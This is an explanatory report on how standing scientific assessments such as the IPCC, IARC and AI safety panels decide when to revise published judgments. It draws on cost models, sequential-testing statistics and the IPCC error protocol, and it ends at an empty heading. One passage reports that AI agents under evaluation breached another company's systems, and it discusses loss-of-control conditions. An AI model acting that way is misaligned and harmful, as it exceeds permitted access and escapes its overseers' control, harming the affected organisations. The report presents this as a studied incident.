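# When Standing Scientific Risk Assessments Should Revise Their Judgments Between Full Editions

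## What standing risk assessments are and how their judgments change

A standing assessment is a body, or a series of reports, with a continuing mandate to judge the evidence on a risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example. Others cover the causes of cancer, health guidance, the stability of the financial system and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers continue to produce evidence after a judgment is published. Each body therefore has to decide when to change a published judgment before its next full edition (the complete, fully reviewed report or evaluation), and how to do so without losing the confidence of the governments that rely on it.

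Assessors read the whole literature, including studies that contradict each other, and judge how much confidence it supports, whereas a single study reports what one team found with one method. IPCC authors cited over 66,000 sources in their sixth assessment, according to the IPCC (2024). The IPCC takes no measurements and runs no climate models of its own.

A regulator deciding whether to ban a pesticide or set an exposure limit weighs cost and law alongside the science. Most standing assessors do not make such decisions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which it describes as the responsibility of individual governments or organisations (IARC, 2019). The distinction between assessors and regulators is not strict, since the World Health Organization recommends treatments and one of the financial bodies below can give orders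 to regulators.

Some expert groups deliver one report and disband. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI began in 2023, delivered *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024 and then ended its work. If a finding in that report turns out to be wrong, nobody has the job of changing it. The body's members proposed a permanent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In its *FAQ*, the panel describes the advisory body as time-bound and itself as a standing mechanism that must give governments a report every year.

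### The bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports, which the IPCC (2024) says lay out options without telling policymakers which to choose. It publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the United Nations University's *5 Things You Need to Know About the IPCC*, with special reports on single issues in between.

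IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, has run its Monographs programme since 1971. For each volume, a group of outside experts meets in Lyon for about eight days and classifies one or more "agents" by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. An agent may be a chemical, a virus or an occupation.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, issues guidelines with recommendations for clinicians and health ministries, such as which drug to give to which patients. Expert panels rate the evidence before making recommendations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO ran some guidelines as living guidelines, meaning that staff searched continually for new evidence and individual recommendations changed as it arrived.

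Financial stability bodies watch for weaknesses that could bring down many institutions at once. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to monitor the world's financial system and coordinate national rules, but it cannot legally bind its members. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors the United Kingdom's financial system, publishes a Financial Stability Report twice a year and can direct regulators to act. The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010, and it can issue warnings and recommendations to governments and supervisors. All three can speak outside their regular schedules, and an alert or measure issued this way is an off-cycle warning.

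Two international assessments cover AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 intergovernmental summit at Bletchley Park. An interim report preceded the first full edition of January 2025, according to the page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

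The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a wider brief, which covers the benefits of AI as well as its harms but excludes military uses. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first assessment and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

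### Hazard and risk

These bodies differ in what they judge. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while a risk is how likely the harm is and how large. IARC judges hazards. The preamble that governs its evaluations defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. IARC (2024) illustrates the difference with tobacco smoking. Tobacco smoke is a hazard because it can cause cancer, but how likely a given smoker is to fall ill depends on how much they smoke and for how many years.

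IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because it reasons that exposure may be widespread and has not been measured in many populations. Readers have understandably confused hazard with risk, since the programme's original title referred to evaluating carcinogenic "risk" and IARC replaced that word with "hazards" only in 2019. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* argues that the agency's terms mislead, but it also gives an example of a hazard finding that influenced policy without an estimate of risk. In 2009 IARC placed tanning devices that emit ultraviolet light in Group 1, its category for agents that cause cancer in humans. Governments later restricted or banned them, and a pooled analysis of studies found that indoor tanning fell significantly after the restrictions.

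Hazard judgments and risk judgments need revision for different reasons. A hazard judgment needs changing when researchers learn something new about the agent. A risk judgment can also become wrong because exposure has grown, even if knowledge of the agent hasn't changed. For example, if banks hold three times as many of a certain type of loan as they did last year, the danger to the financial system rises even if each loan is no more likely to default. A body that judges risks therefore has to monitor exposure as well as new research.

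### Why an edition is already old when it appears

Every full edition has an evidence cut-off, the date after which its authors consider no new studies. The IPCC sets one for each working group at the start of an assessment, to balance being up to date with giving authors time to evaluate everything they include. For the sixth assessment, the date fell one to three months before the authors finished their final draft. The physical science volume covered papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, according to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* summary. The IPCC published the volume about six months later, in August.

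The evidence in an assessment is older still, because papers spend months under journal review before acceptance. The IPCC's *Cut-Off Dates for literature to be considered for AR5* (2012) lists two deadlines for the physical science volume of the fifth assessment. Researchers had to submit a paper by 31 July 2012, and a journal had to accept it by 15 March 2013. The volume came out in September 2013, but it could not include a result that a team wrote up in the autumn of 2012, however strong. The working group on impacts had later deadlines, with acceptance by 31 August 2013, so parts of the same assessment rested on evidence of different ages.

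Review takes up most of the remaining time. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page, outside experts volunteer to comment on a draft, and the authors consider every comment before they prepare the next one. Governments trust the result largely because of this review, and a body that skipped it would be faster but probably less believed.

IARC partly avoids the delay by publishing its classifications before the full documentation. Its call for data closes about a month before the expert meeting. A summary of the classifications appears two to four weeks after the meeting, and the full volume, with the complete reasoning, about nine months after it.

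The AI assessments have a shorter gap between evidence and publication. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026. The gap was even shorter for the UN panel, whose preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites a data page dated 28 May 2026, less than five weeks before publication on 1 July.

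Most of the lag builds up after an edition is published. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. If that growth was steady, the figure rises by about a fifth in two months and triples over the following year, while the edition is still the current one. Climate science changes more slowly, but its editions also have to last longer. When Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, spoke in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science for climate action*, the sixth assessment had ended more than two years earlier, and the next report, on cities, was not due until 2027.

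### Kinds of change

An example shows what a body can do in that interval. A hypothetical panel issues a full edition every five years on the health effects of workshop chemicals. In its 2020 edition, with a cut-off of June 2019, the panel judged with medium confidence that a certain varnish solvent does not damage the lungs of people who work with it.

Soon after publication, a reader notices that the edition gives 4,100 workers for a study that had enrolled 1,400, and the panel posts an erratum. An erratum corrects something that was already wrong on the evidence available at the time of writing. The IPCC's fact sheet on alleged errors likewise limits errata to mistakes of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. New knowledge from after the cut-off does not qualify, and neither does a new interpretation of old evidence. So if a statistician reanalyses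 the solvent studies in 2021 with a better method and gets a different answer, the panel cannot issue an erratum, even though there are no new data.

Later in 2021 two small studies of the solvent appear. The panel's members read them, find no reason to change their view, and publish a dated paragraph saying so. Without that paragraph, readers could not tell whether the panel had looked at the new evidence and been unmoved or nobody had looked. Writing the paragraph takes little effort, but the reading that must come first takes much more.

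In 2022 a study of 9,000 shipyard workers finds weaker lungs among those who used the solvent, but many of them also smoked. The panel publishes an eight-page interim update, a shorter publication between full editions that assesses new evidence. In it, the panel discusses the study and its weaknesses, keeps the judgment and lowers its confidence from medium to low.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief in September 2026, less than three months after its preliminary report. The brief assessed an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together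 in 2026* (2026).

By 2023 a second large study of the solvent, this time of people who had never smoked, agrees with the first. The panel convenes a new group of experts to review all the evidence, old and new, and make a new formal judgment on the same question. This is a re-evaluation, which differs from an interim update because it starts again from the full evidence instead of adding to the old judgment. IARC also requires its experts to work this way when they return to an agent.

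The new group concludes that the solvent probably does damage the lungs. This is a reversal, a change to the opposite judgment or recommendation. If the group had found harm only among people who spray the solvent in unventilated rooms, it would have refined the old judgment instead. A reversal is a result, and re-evaluation is a procedure that may not produce one, because experts may reach the same answer as before. A panel in a hurry might also reverse its judgment in an eight-page update, without a re-evaluation.

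A different verdict from a different body is none of these things, although it can look like one to a minister. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September, presenting the UN panel's brief, Bengio said that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had all occurred together in a real system. Some of this apparent change of mind comes from a difference in definition. The February report used the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while the UN panel applied it wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a lower threshold.

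### Revising too late and revising too soon

If the solvent panel waits for its 2025 edition, workshops will keep spraying for three years after the first serious warning, and the officials who allow it can point to a published judgment that supports them. If the panel reverses itself on the shipyard study alone, and smoking turns out to have caused the weak lungs, governments will have to lift a ban they should never have imposed, after manufacturers have paid to switch to something else. The panel's next warning may then be taken less seriously.

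Both AI assessments describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Assessors face a version of this dilemma too, but most of them can only publish judgments, whose value depends on readers' trust. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they lose authority when it fails. He is mainly concerned with political influence on scientists, but the timing of revisions can upset the same balance, because a panel loses credibility with researchers when its judgments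 are out of date and may lose the patience of governments if it reverses them repeatedly.

A body can set in advance its cadence, the fixed interval at which it publishes or reviews its judgments, and its triggers, the events or findings that start a revision regardless of the schedule. It can also set an evidence threshold, which is how strong new evidence must be before a judgment changes, but this is the hardest to fix. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report that in a field moving this fast "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". That commitment doesn't establish a threshold, such as whether one large study of shipyard workers is enough to change a judgment.

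## Theory: the cost of revising late and the cost of revising often

Every revision places some burden on a standing assessment, and an unrevised judgment does more harm the longer it stands. If an assessment body knew the size of both the burden and the harm, it could calculate how often to revise. No assessment body knows them exactly, but a simple model with made-up numbers shows how the best interval between revisions depends on each.

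### The best interval between revisions

Let K be the cost of one revision, including the authors' time, the review and the work governments do to absorb the change. A fresh judgment does no harm, and each month of age adds h to the harm it does per month. If h is 1, a three-month-old judgment does harm at a rate of 3 units a month and a ten-month-old one at a rate of 10.

If the body revises every T months, the monthly harm climbs from zero to hT and then drops back to zero, so it averages hT/2. The body also pays K once every T months, which comes to K/T a month. Adding the two gives

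average monthly cost = K/T + hT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2K/h)

Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, since each delivery has a fixed cost and goods cost money to store.

With K = 18 and h = 1, the best interval is √36, or 6 months, and the average cost is 6 units a month. Revising every month would cost 18.5 units a month, and revising every two years would cost 12.75. The body doesn't have to hit the best interval exactly, because revising every 3 months or every 12 costs 7.5, only a quarter more than the minimum.

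In a field that moves four times as fast, h is 4 and the best interval falls to 3 months. The interval halves rather than shrinking to a quarter because each revision still costs 18. At that interval, the fast field's cost is 12 units a month, twice the slow field's minimum. With only a yearly edition, it would be 25.5 units a month.

The best interval is longer if governments trust the body a little less each time it revises a judgment. If that loss of credibility adds 54 units to K, raising it from 18 to 72, the best interval doubles to 12 months in the slow field and goes back up to 6 in the fast field. Two people who agree about how fast AI is moving could therefore disagree about how often to report on it, because one of them thinks revisions reduce governments' trust more. Studies of how quickly findings go out of date give some idea of h, and experiments on trust give some idea of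 the credibility part of K, but nobody has measured either in units that would fit the formula.

The model also assumes that judgments age smoothly, but some stay right for years and then suddenly become wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of a discovery that overturns the judgment, after which the judgment does 100 units of harm a month. Expected monthly harm still rises by about 1 unit with each month since the last revision, so the formula still gives an interval of 6 months between revisions. But if a discovery does come, the wrong judgment stands for another three months on average and does 300 units of harm, when the body could have revised it at once at a cost of 18 units.

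The model also omits differences in stakes. Governments have written some of a full edition's judgments into law, while hardly anyone uses others. Each judgment has its own K and h, so a single interval for the whole edition suits few of them. Governments also make decisions on fixed dates, so an update is far more useful a week before a treaty meeting than a week after it.

### Calendar rules and trigger rules

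Under a calendar rule, the body revises only on scheduled dates, so governments can plan for the new edition and the body can recruit authors in advance. Lobbyists find it harder to force or block a revision. The body also has to review the evidence when nobody is pressing it to, which helps it catch slow changes. But the body may spend 18 units on an edition that changes nothing, or leave a wrong judgment standing for months until the next scheduled date.

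A trigger rule might start a revision whenever a study of more than 5,000 workers contradicts the current judgment. This is faster after a discovery and takes less work in quiet years. However, someone has to watch for new studies and decide whether they qualify, and a manufacturer and a trade union may well disagree about that decision. Triggers can also miss gradual change. Ten studies of 1,000 workers each might together be more convincing than one study of 5,000, but none of them would trigger a revision.

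The two rules combine well because looking at new evidence and changing a judgment have different costs, which K combines into a single figure. Reading a year's new studies might cost 2 units, while rewriting a published judgment, sending it out for review and explaining it to governments costs 16 or 70. A body can therefore look often if it changes a judgment only when the evidence justifies it. Cochrane (2022), an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, does this. It expects its authors to assess periodically whether every review needs an update, and recognises that some areas of research move much faster than others. The cost of an update remains high because *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) requires it to meet the standards of any new review and to report clearly what has changed.

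### Two thresholds instead of one

Frequent reviews can lead to repeated reversals when the evidence is close to balanced. Suppose the panel on workshop chemicals reviews its varnish solvent every year and calls it harmful whenever it thinks harm is more likely than not. Over five years, its estimates of the probability of harm are 48%, 53%, 47%, 54%, and 49%. The panel reverses its judgment four times even though the evidence has barely changed.

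The remedy for frequent reversals is to set one threshold for changing a judgment and a different one for changing it back. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, may turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21 to avoid switching constantly.

The gap between the thresholds for switching judgments should depend on how much harm a switch itself does. Suppose a wrong judgment in either direction does 100 units of harm before the next review. If the probability that the solvent is harmful is p, calling it safe does 100p units of harm on average, and calling it harmful does 100(1 − p). Switching from "safe" to "harmful" therefore prevents 100(2p − 1) units on average. At 50% this benefit is zero, so a switch that does any harm itself is a net loss. If each switch does 30 units of harm, the panel should switch to "harmful" only above 65% and back to "safe" only below 35%. In the example above,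 it would not have switched. A fuller calculation would widen the gap, because the evidence may soon move back, and waiting would then avoid two switches.

The gap delays revision, so at 60% the panel would still call the solvent safe while believing that it probably isn't. It can avoid misleading anyone by publishing its confidence along with its judgment, as it did when it kept its judgment after the shipyard study but lowered its confidence from medium to low.

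### Acting on weaker evidence

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Workers who get no warning of a real danger permanently lose lung function, while a false alarm makes workshops pay for a substitute. If the first mistake causes a loss of 90 units a year and the second a loss of 10, warning has the lower expected loss whenever 90p > 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. This is true when p is above 10%.

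Now suppose that the panel puts the probability at 20%, and that a study due in a year will settle the question. Staying silent until then has an expected loss of 18 units (20% of 90), while warning has an expected loss of 8 (80% of 10). The study is still worth having, because without it the panel would keep up a warning that is probably a false alarm, with an expected loss of 8 units a year. But the panel can use the result only once it arrives, so waiting for it doesn't justify silence in the meantime. A weaker study that could move the estimate only to 15% or 25% would have no value for this decision, since the panel would warn in either case. Economists call this a value-of-information calculation.

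The main objection to warning is that the panel will probably have to withdraw the warning, which may damage its credibility. If that damage is 10 units, the expected loss from warning is 16, still less than the 18 from silence. If it is 15, the expected loss from warning is 20, and silence is better. Workers bear the harm of a missed danger, but the panel's members bear much of the embarrassment of a withdrawn warning, so a panel that protects its own reputation will stay silent more often than workers would want.

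The argument supports a low threshold for warning about the solvent, but not for judging it harmful. A panel can warn when the probability of harm is 20% and say openly that the solvent is probably safe.

### Repeated looks at accumulating evidence

A panel that reviews the evidence often also has more chances to see an effect that isn't there. Suppose the solvent is harmless, and every year the panel pools all the studies so far and tests whether exposed workers have weaker lungs. At the conventional 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the panel revises its judgment at the first positive result, its chance of revising wrongly grows with each test.

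In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed how repeatedly testing accumulating data raises the chance of a false positive. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) report in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were unrelated, but each year's pool contains all the earlier studies, so the results tend to agree. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments, along with the stricter level that each test must meet to keep the overall risk at 5%.

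| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level needed at each test to keep the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With a thousand tests the chance of a false positive is 53%, and unlimited testing makes one certain. Pocock applied the correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, with an analysis after about every 25 patients. At the fifth analysis the difference between the treatments was significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected level of 1.58%, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

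Statisticians have since developed other corrections. Pocock's method requires equally strong evidence at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks, the formula in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets the threshold at the first look more than twice as high as at the last. Gordon Lan and David DeMets then let researchers divide the 5% over the course of a trial without fixing the dates of the looks in advance. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) requires a result to be significant at several looks before anyone declares it, and in exchange sets a lower threshold at each look. Bax and colleagues designed the method for companies that compare two versions of a product, but an assessment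 body could also require a finding to persist before acting on it.

Most of these methods assume that researchers know roughly how much data they will eventually collect. A standing assessment has no planned end, and its members don't decide which studies other people run. Those decisions can distort the evidence, because a false positive may attract follow-up studies and then remain in the pooled average, while a false negative may end research on the question. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by using wider confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. These intervals extend about three standard errors either side of the estimate instead of two, and the 95% guarantee holds however often anyone updates the analysis.

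They first used the method on trials of whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine protects health workers from COVID-19. By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, interim data from two trials let them conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. With seven trials pooled, they estimated the ratio of infection rates at 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.27, compared with about 0.83 to 1.16 for a conventional interval. The extra width is unnecessary when nobody expects new data and earlier results did not influence which studies took place, as with five mpox treatment trials that started independently after the 2022 emergency.

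An example from emergency medicine shows how unadjusted significance thresholds can lead to premature recommendations. Four trials of cooling unconscious patients to 33–34°C after cardiac arrest together suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, just significant at the 5% level. International guidelines recommended cooling for the next ten years, during which nobody ran another trial comparing it with no temperature control. A larger trial then compared cooling to 33°C with 36°C. When Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017) added it to the pool in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the effect was no longer significant. They also reanalysed the original four trials with a significance boundary adjusted for repeated testing and the small number of patients. The corrected interval ran from a 37% reduction in the risk of death to a 12% increase, too wide to support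 a recommendation. The early result seems to have discouraged the trials that would have corrected it sooner.

In 2017 an expert panel at Cochrane recommended against such corrections in evidence reviews in most circumstances. It held that a review should present the best evidence to date, and that past or planned analyses should not affect how people interpret it. Stopping rules suit a trial, where one group makes one binding decision, but many people use a review to make different decisions, each with their own threshold. The panel preferred that authors report an effect's size and uncertainty without declaring the effect present or absent, and it thought formal decision analysis more informative than any significance test.

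Both arguments have merit, and which one applies depends on what the assessor publishes. A body that reports an estimate with a range can update it as often as it likes, provided readers don't treat each crossing of the 5% significance threshold as a discovery. A body that puts substances into categories, as IARC does, is closer to a trial with a stopping rule, because regulators act when the category changes. It therefore has more reason to require stronger evidence the more often it reviews a substance. That stricter standard also delays recognition of real dangers, so it makes sense to apply it to category changes and allow provisional warnings on weaker evidence.

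### Why good revisions are hard to predict

If a panel expects to raise its estimate of a solvent's danger next year, it has a reason to raise it now. An estimate that already uses all the available evidence should change only when something unexpected is found, so past revisions should not predict the next one. Nordhaus (1987) used this principle in *Forecasting Efficiency* to test forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated. Forecasters who had just revised upwards tended to do so again, because they were using new information too slowly.

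An assessment body can run a rough version of this test on its own record. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, the chance of five upward revisions in a row is ½⁵, or 1 in 32. A run that long suggests that the body is under-reacting and that its current estimate is probably still too low. The body should allow for the number of judgments it makes, however, because 30 judgments revised five times each would produce about one such run by chance.

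In successive editions of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson forecast when the Soviet economy might overtake the American one, and he kept moving the date later. By the 1980 edition the forecast was 2002 to 2012. According to a passage quoted in *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), later editions did not acknowledge the earlier failures. Each postponement was small, so readers of a single edition had little reason to suspect the forecast, but anyone who compared editions could have guessed that the date would move later again in the next one.

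The test has limits because upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make them surer, because there is a 99% chance of moving up by one point and a 1% chance of moving down by 99. Only the average change has to be zero. A panel with an 80% chance of raising its estimate by 1 point and a 20% chance of lowering it by 4 at each revision would see five rises in a row about a third of the time, without making any mistake. Large rises are harder to explain without a mistake. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By the same rule, a body that starts at 1% should give at most a 1 in 32 chance to its estimate doubling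 five times, to 32%.

Slow learning can also be rational. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) simulated forecasters who use all the data correctly but don't know how the economy works. They made the same kinds of predictable errors as professional forecasters, because quarterly data reveal long-run behaviour very slowly. In some simulations they were still far from the truth after 70 years. Nobody knows the underlying process in a new subject such as AI risk either. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a good reason for a body to re-examine its assumptions, but it doesn't prove that anyone ignored evidence.

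Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that also detects the opposite fault, revising too much. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who handles evidence correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. A panel that goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and back again has a movement of 0.16 and no fall in uncertainty. One such episode could be bad luck, but repeated episodes mean that the panel is reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been.

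### Advisers with reputations

Forecasters sometimes revise too little and sometimes too much, and concern for reputation can explain both. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole modelled a manager who receives private information over time about how much to invest in a project and wants to look talented. Observers cannot see the information, only how the manager's decisions change. Talented managers have more accurate information and respond to it more strongly, so at the start other managers imitate them by over-reacting to new information. Later, managers revise too little, even when the new information is good, because a big change of course suggests that their earlier decisions rested on poor information.

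In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 adjustments by four major economic forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, which fits an aversion to large, rapid changes that might look inconsistent.

If the model carries over from managers to institutions, a new panel is more likely to overreact to a striking event, and an established one is more likely to defend what it has already published. The model may not carry over, because an institution can replace the people who made the earlier judgment. The experts IARC convenes to re-evaluate a substance may not be the ones who classified it before, so they have less to lose by disagreeing with the earlier group, although the agency's name is still on both verdicts. A body can also publish its thresholds for revising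 before the evidence arrives. Readers can then see that a changed judgment followed the body's own rule, and they learn less from the change about the earlier authors' competence.

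## Written rules at the IPCC and IARC

The IPCC and IARC both set rules in advance for changing a published judgment, so outsiders can check a revision against those rules. The IPCC's rules for changing published text cover only mistakes, while IARC's determine which old judgments a new group of experts will reopen.

### How the IPCC corrects an error

Governments adopted the IPCC's Error Protocol in May 2011, after a false claim about the melting of Himalayan glaciers embarrassed the organisation and an outside review urged reform. The IPCC (2013) amended the protocol two years later, and the current text is a decision tree.

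Suppose a hydrologist notices that a chapter overstates the decline in a river's flow because its authors misread a table. She writes to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs the claim and passes it to the co-chairs of the responsible working group (physical science, impacts or mitigation). The group's current co-chairs and its current bureau, a small body of scientists whom governments elect, decide whether the claim deserves action, even if the report dates from an earlier cycle. They close the case at this stage only if they all agree that no action is needed.

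Otherwise they consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors agree there is an error, staff correct a simple typing mistake themselves. For anything more serious, the authors draft an erratum and the bureau approves it. When the correction needs knowledge the authors lack, a review team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose a text.

If the authors deny the error, they must explain why in writing. The co-chairs then have two months to appoint a review group, which usually includes two bureau members and an author from the current assessment. The group has two months to reply. If it agrees with the authors, the hydrologist receives an explanation. If it agrees with her and the authors still refuse, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint an independent committee. The committee must include at least three experts who did not draft the chapter and were not lead authors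 or bureau members for that assessment or the current one. It has two months to propose what to do. These deadlines add up to eight months, and several steps, such as the co-chairs' first decision, have no deadline.

Even then, the committee cannot impose a correction. The IPCC posts an ordinary erratum only if the chapter's lead authors agree. If they do not, the chair and co-chairs publish a "Contested Erratum", in which they describe the claimed error and explain that any correction must wait until a later group of authors reassesses the matter.

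Correcting an error in a Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read, also requires government approval. This is because governments "accept" the long chapters without discussing them line by line but "approve" every line of the summary, according to the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013). The full Panel of governments meets only about twice a year, so it may let the IPCC's Executive Committee decide instead. If the error began in a chapter, the authors must correct the chapter first.

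### What the protocol leaves out

The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided at the time. For example, the sixth assessment put average greenhouse gas emissions in 2010–2019 at the equivalent of 55.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) used newer data and methods and put the same average at 53.5 billion tonnes. The IPCC's authors had not misread anything, so a reader who reports the higher figure has no valid claim, and the figure will stay in the published report.

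Readers also cannot use the protocol to pursue a difference of opinion with the authors, or to ask them to consider a study they did not cite unless the study bears directly on an error of fact. Without these limits, anyone who disliked a finding could tie up its authors for eight months. The limits also make an erratum a clear sign that somebody made a mistake, but readers cannot infer from the absence of an erratum that a finding is still right.

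The IPCC's *Errata* page lists corrections to all three volumes of the sixth assessment, dated between July and December 2022, and to the three special reports from the same cycle. The volume on impacts has a main list of errata and seven separate corrections to figures. The IPCC also corrects older reports. In January 2023 it issued errata for its 2005 special report on capturing and storing carbon dioxide.

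The page lists every erratum the IPCC has issued, and none is a Contested Erratum. This may be because authors usually admit their mistakes, or because few people pursue a dispute to the end. Outsiders cannot find out how many claims the IPCC has rejected, because it keeps its log of claims on a protected website.

### Where new climate evidence goes

Evidence that arrives after an IPCC report's cut-off has to wait for another report. The IPCC has a faster format, the technical paper, which governments do not have to approve. But a technical paper can use only material from earlier IPCC reports, so it cannot introduce new findings.

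A special report can include new evidence, but it takes years. The Panel first decides whether to produce one, based on a scoping meeting. Authors then write a draft, experts review it for about eight weeks, and governments and experts review the next draft for at least eight more. Finally, governments approve the summary line by line.

The sixth cycle had three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming (October 2018), land (August 2019), and the ocean and frozen regions (September 2019). They appeared four or five years after the fifth assessment ended, so they served as interim updates on those subjects. The seventh cycle has only one special report, on cities, which is due in March 2027. According to the IPCC, the Panel chose the topic during the previous cycle, so governments were not responding to a recent discovery.

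Everything else waits for the next full assessment, and the gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) lists completion dates of 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023 for the first six. The seventh should end with a synthesis report in the second half of 2029, according to Africa Sustainability Matters (2025), but governments have not agreed when its three main volumes will appear.

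IPCC member governments disagree about whether to finish the volumes of the Seventh Assessment Report in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion after a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

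| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all three volumes before the summit. Even under those options, only the physical science volume would be ready when the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

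Small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three volumes by 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among the countries resisting this. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part.

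The Addis Ababa session was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. At a resumed online session that ended on 4 December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but deferred the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). If Skea was right, the faster options are probably no longer possible.

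A fixed interval would avoid this dispute, since nobody would have to negotiate the date. The IPCC's usual interval is only a habit, and governments set each cycle's schedule by consensus, so a few of them can delay it. The IPCC must also review its procedures at least every five years, but in March 2026 governments postponed the review without setting a date.

### Annual updates by outside scientists

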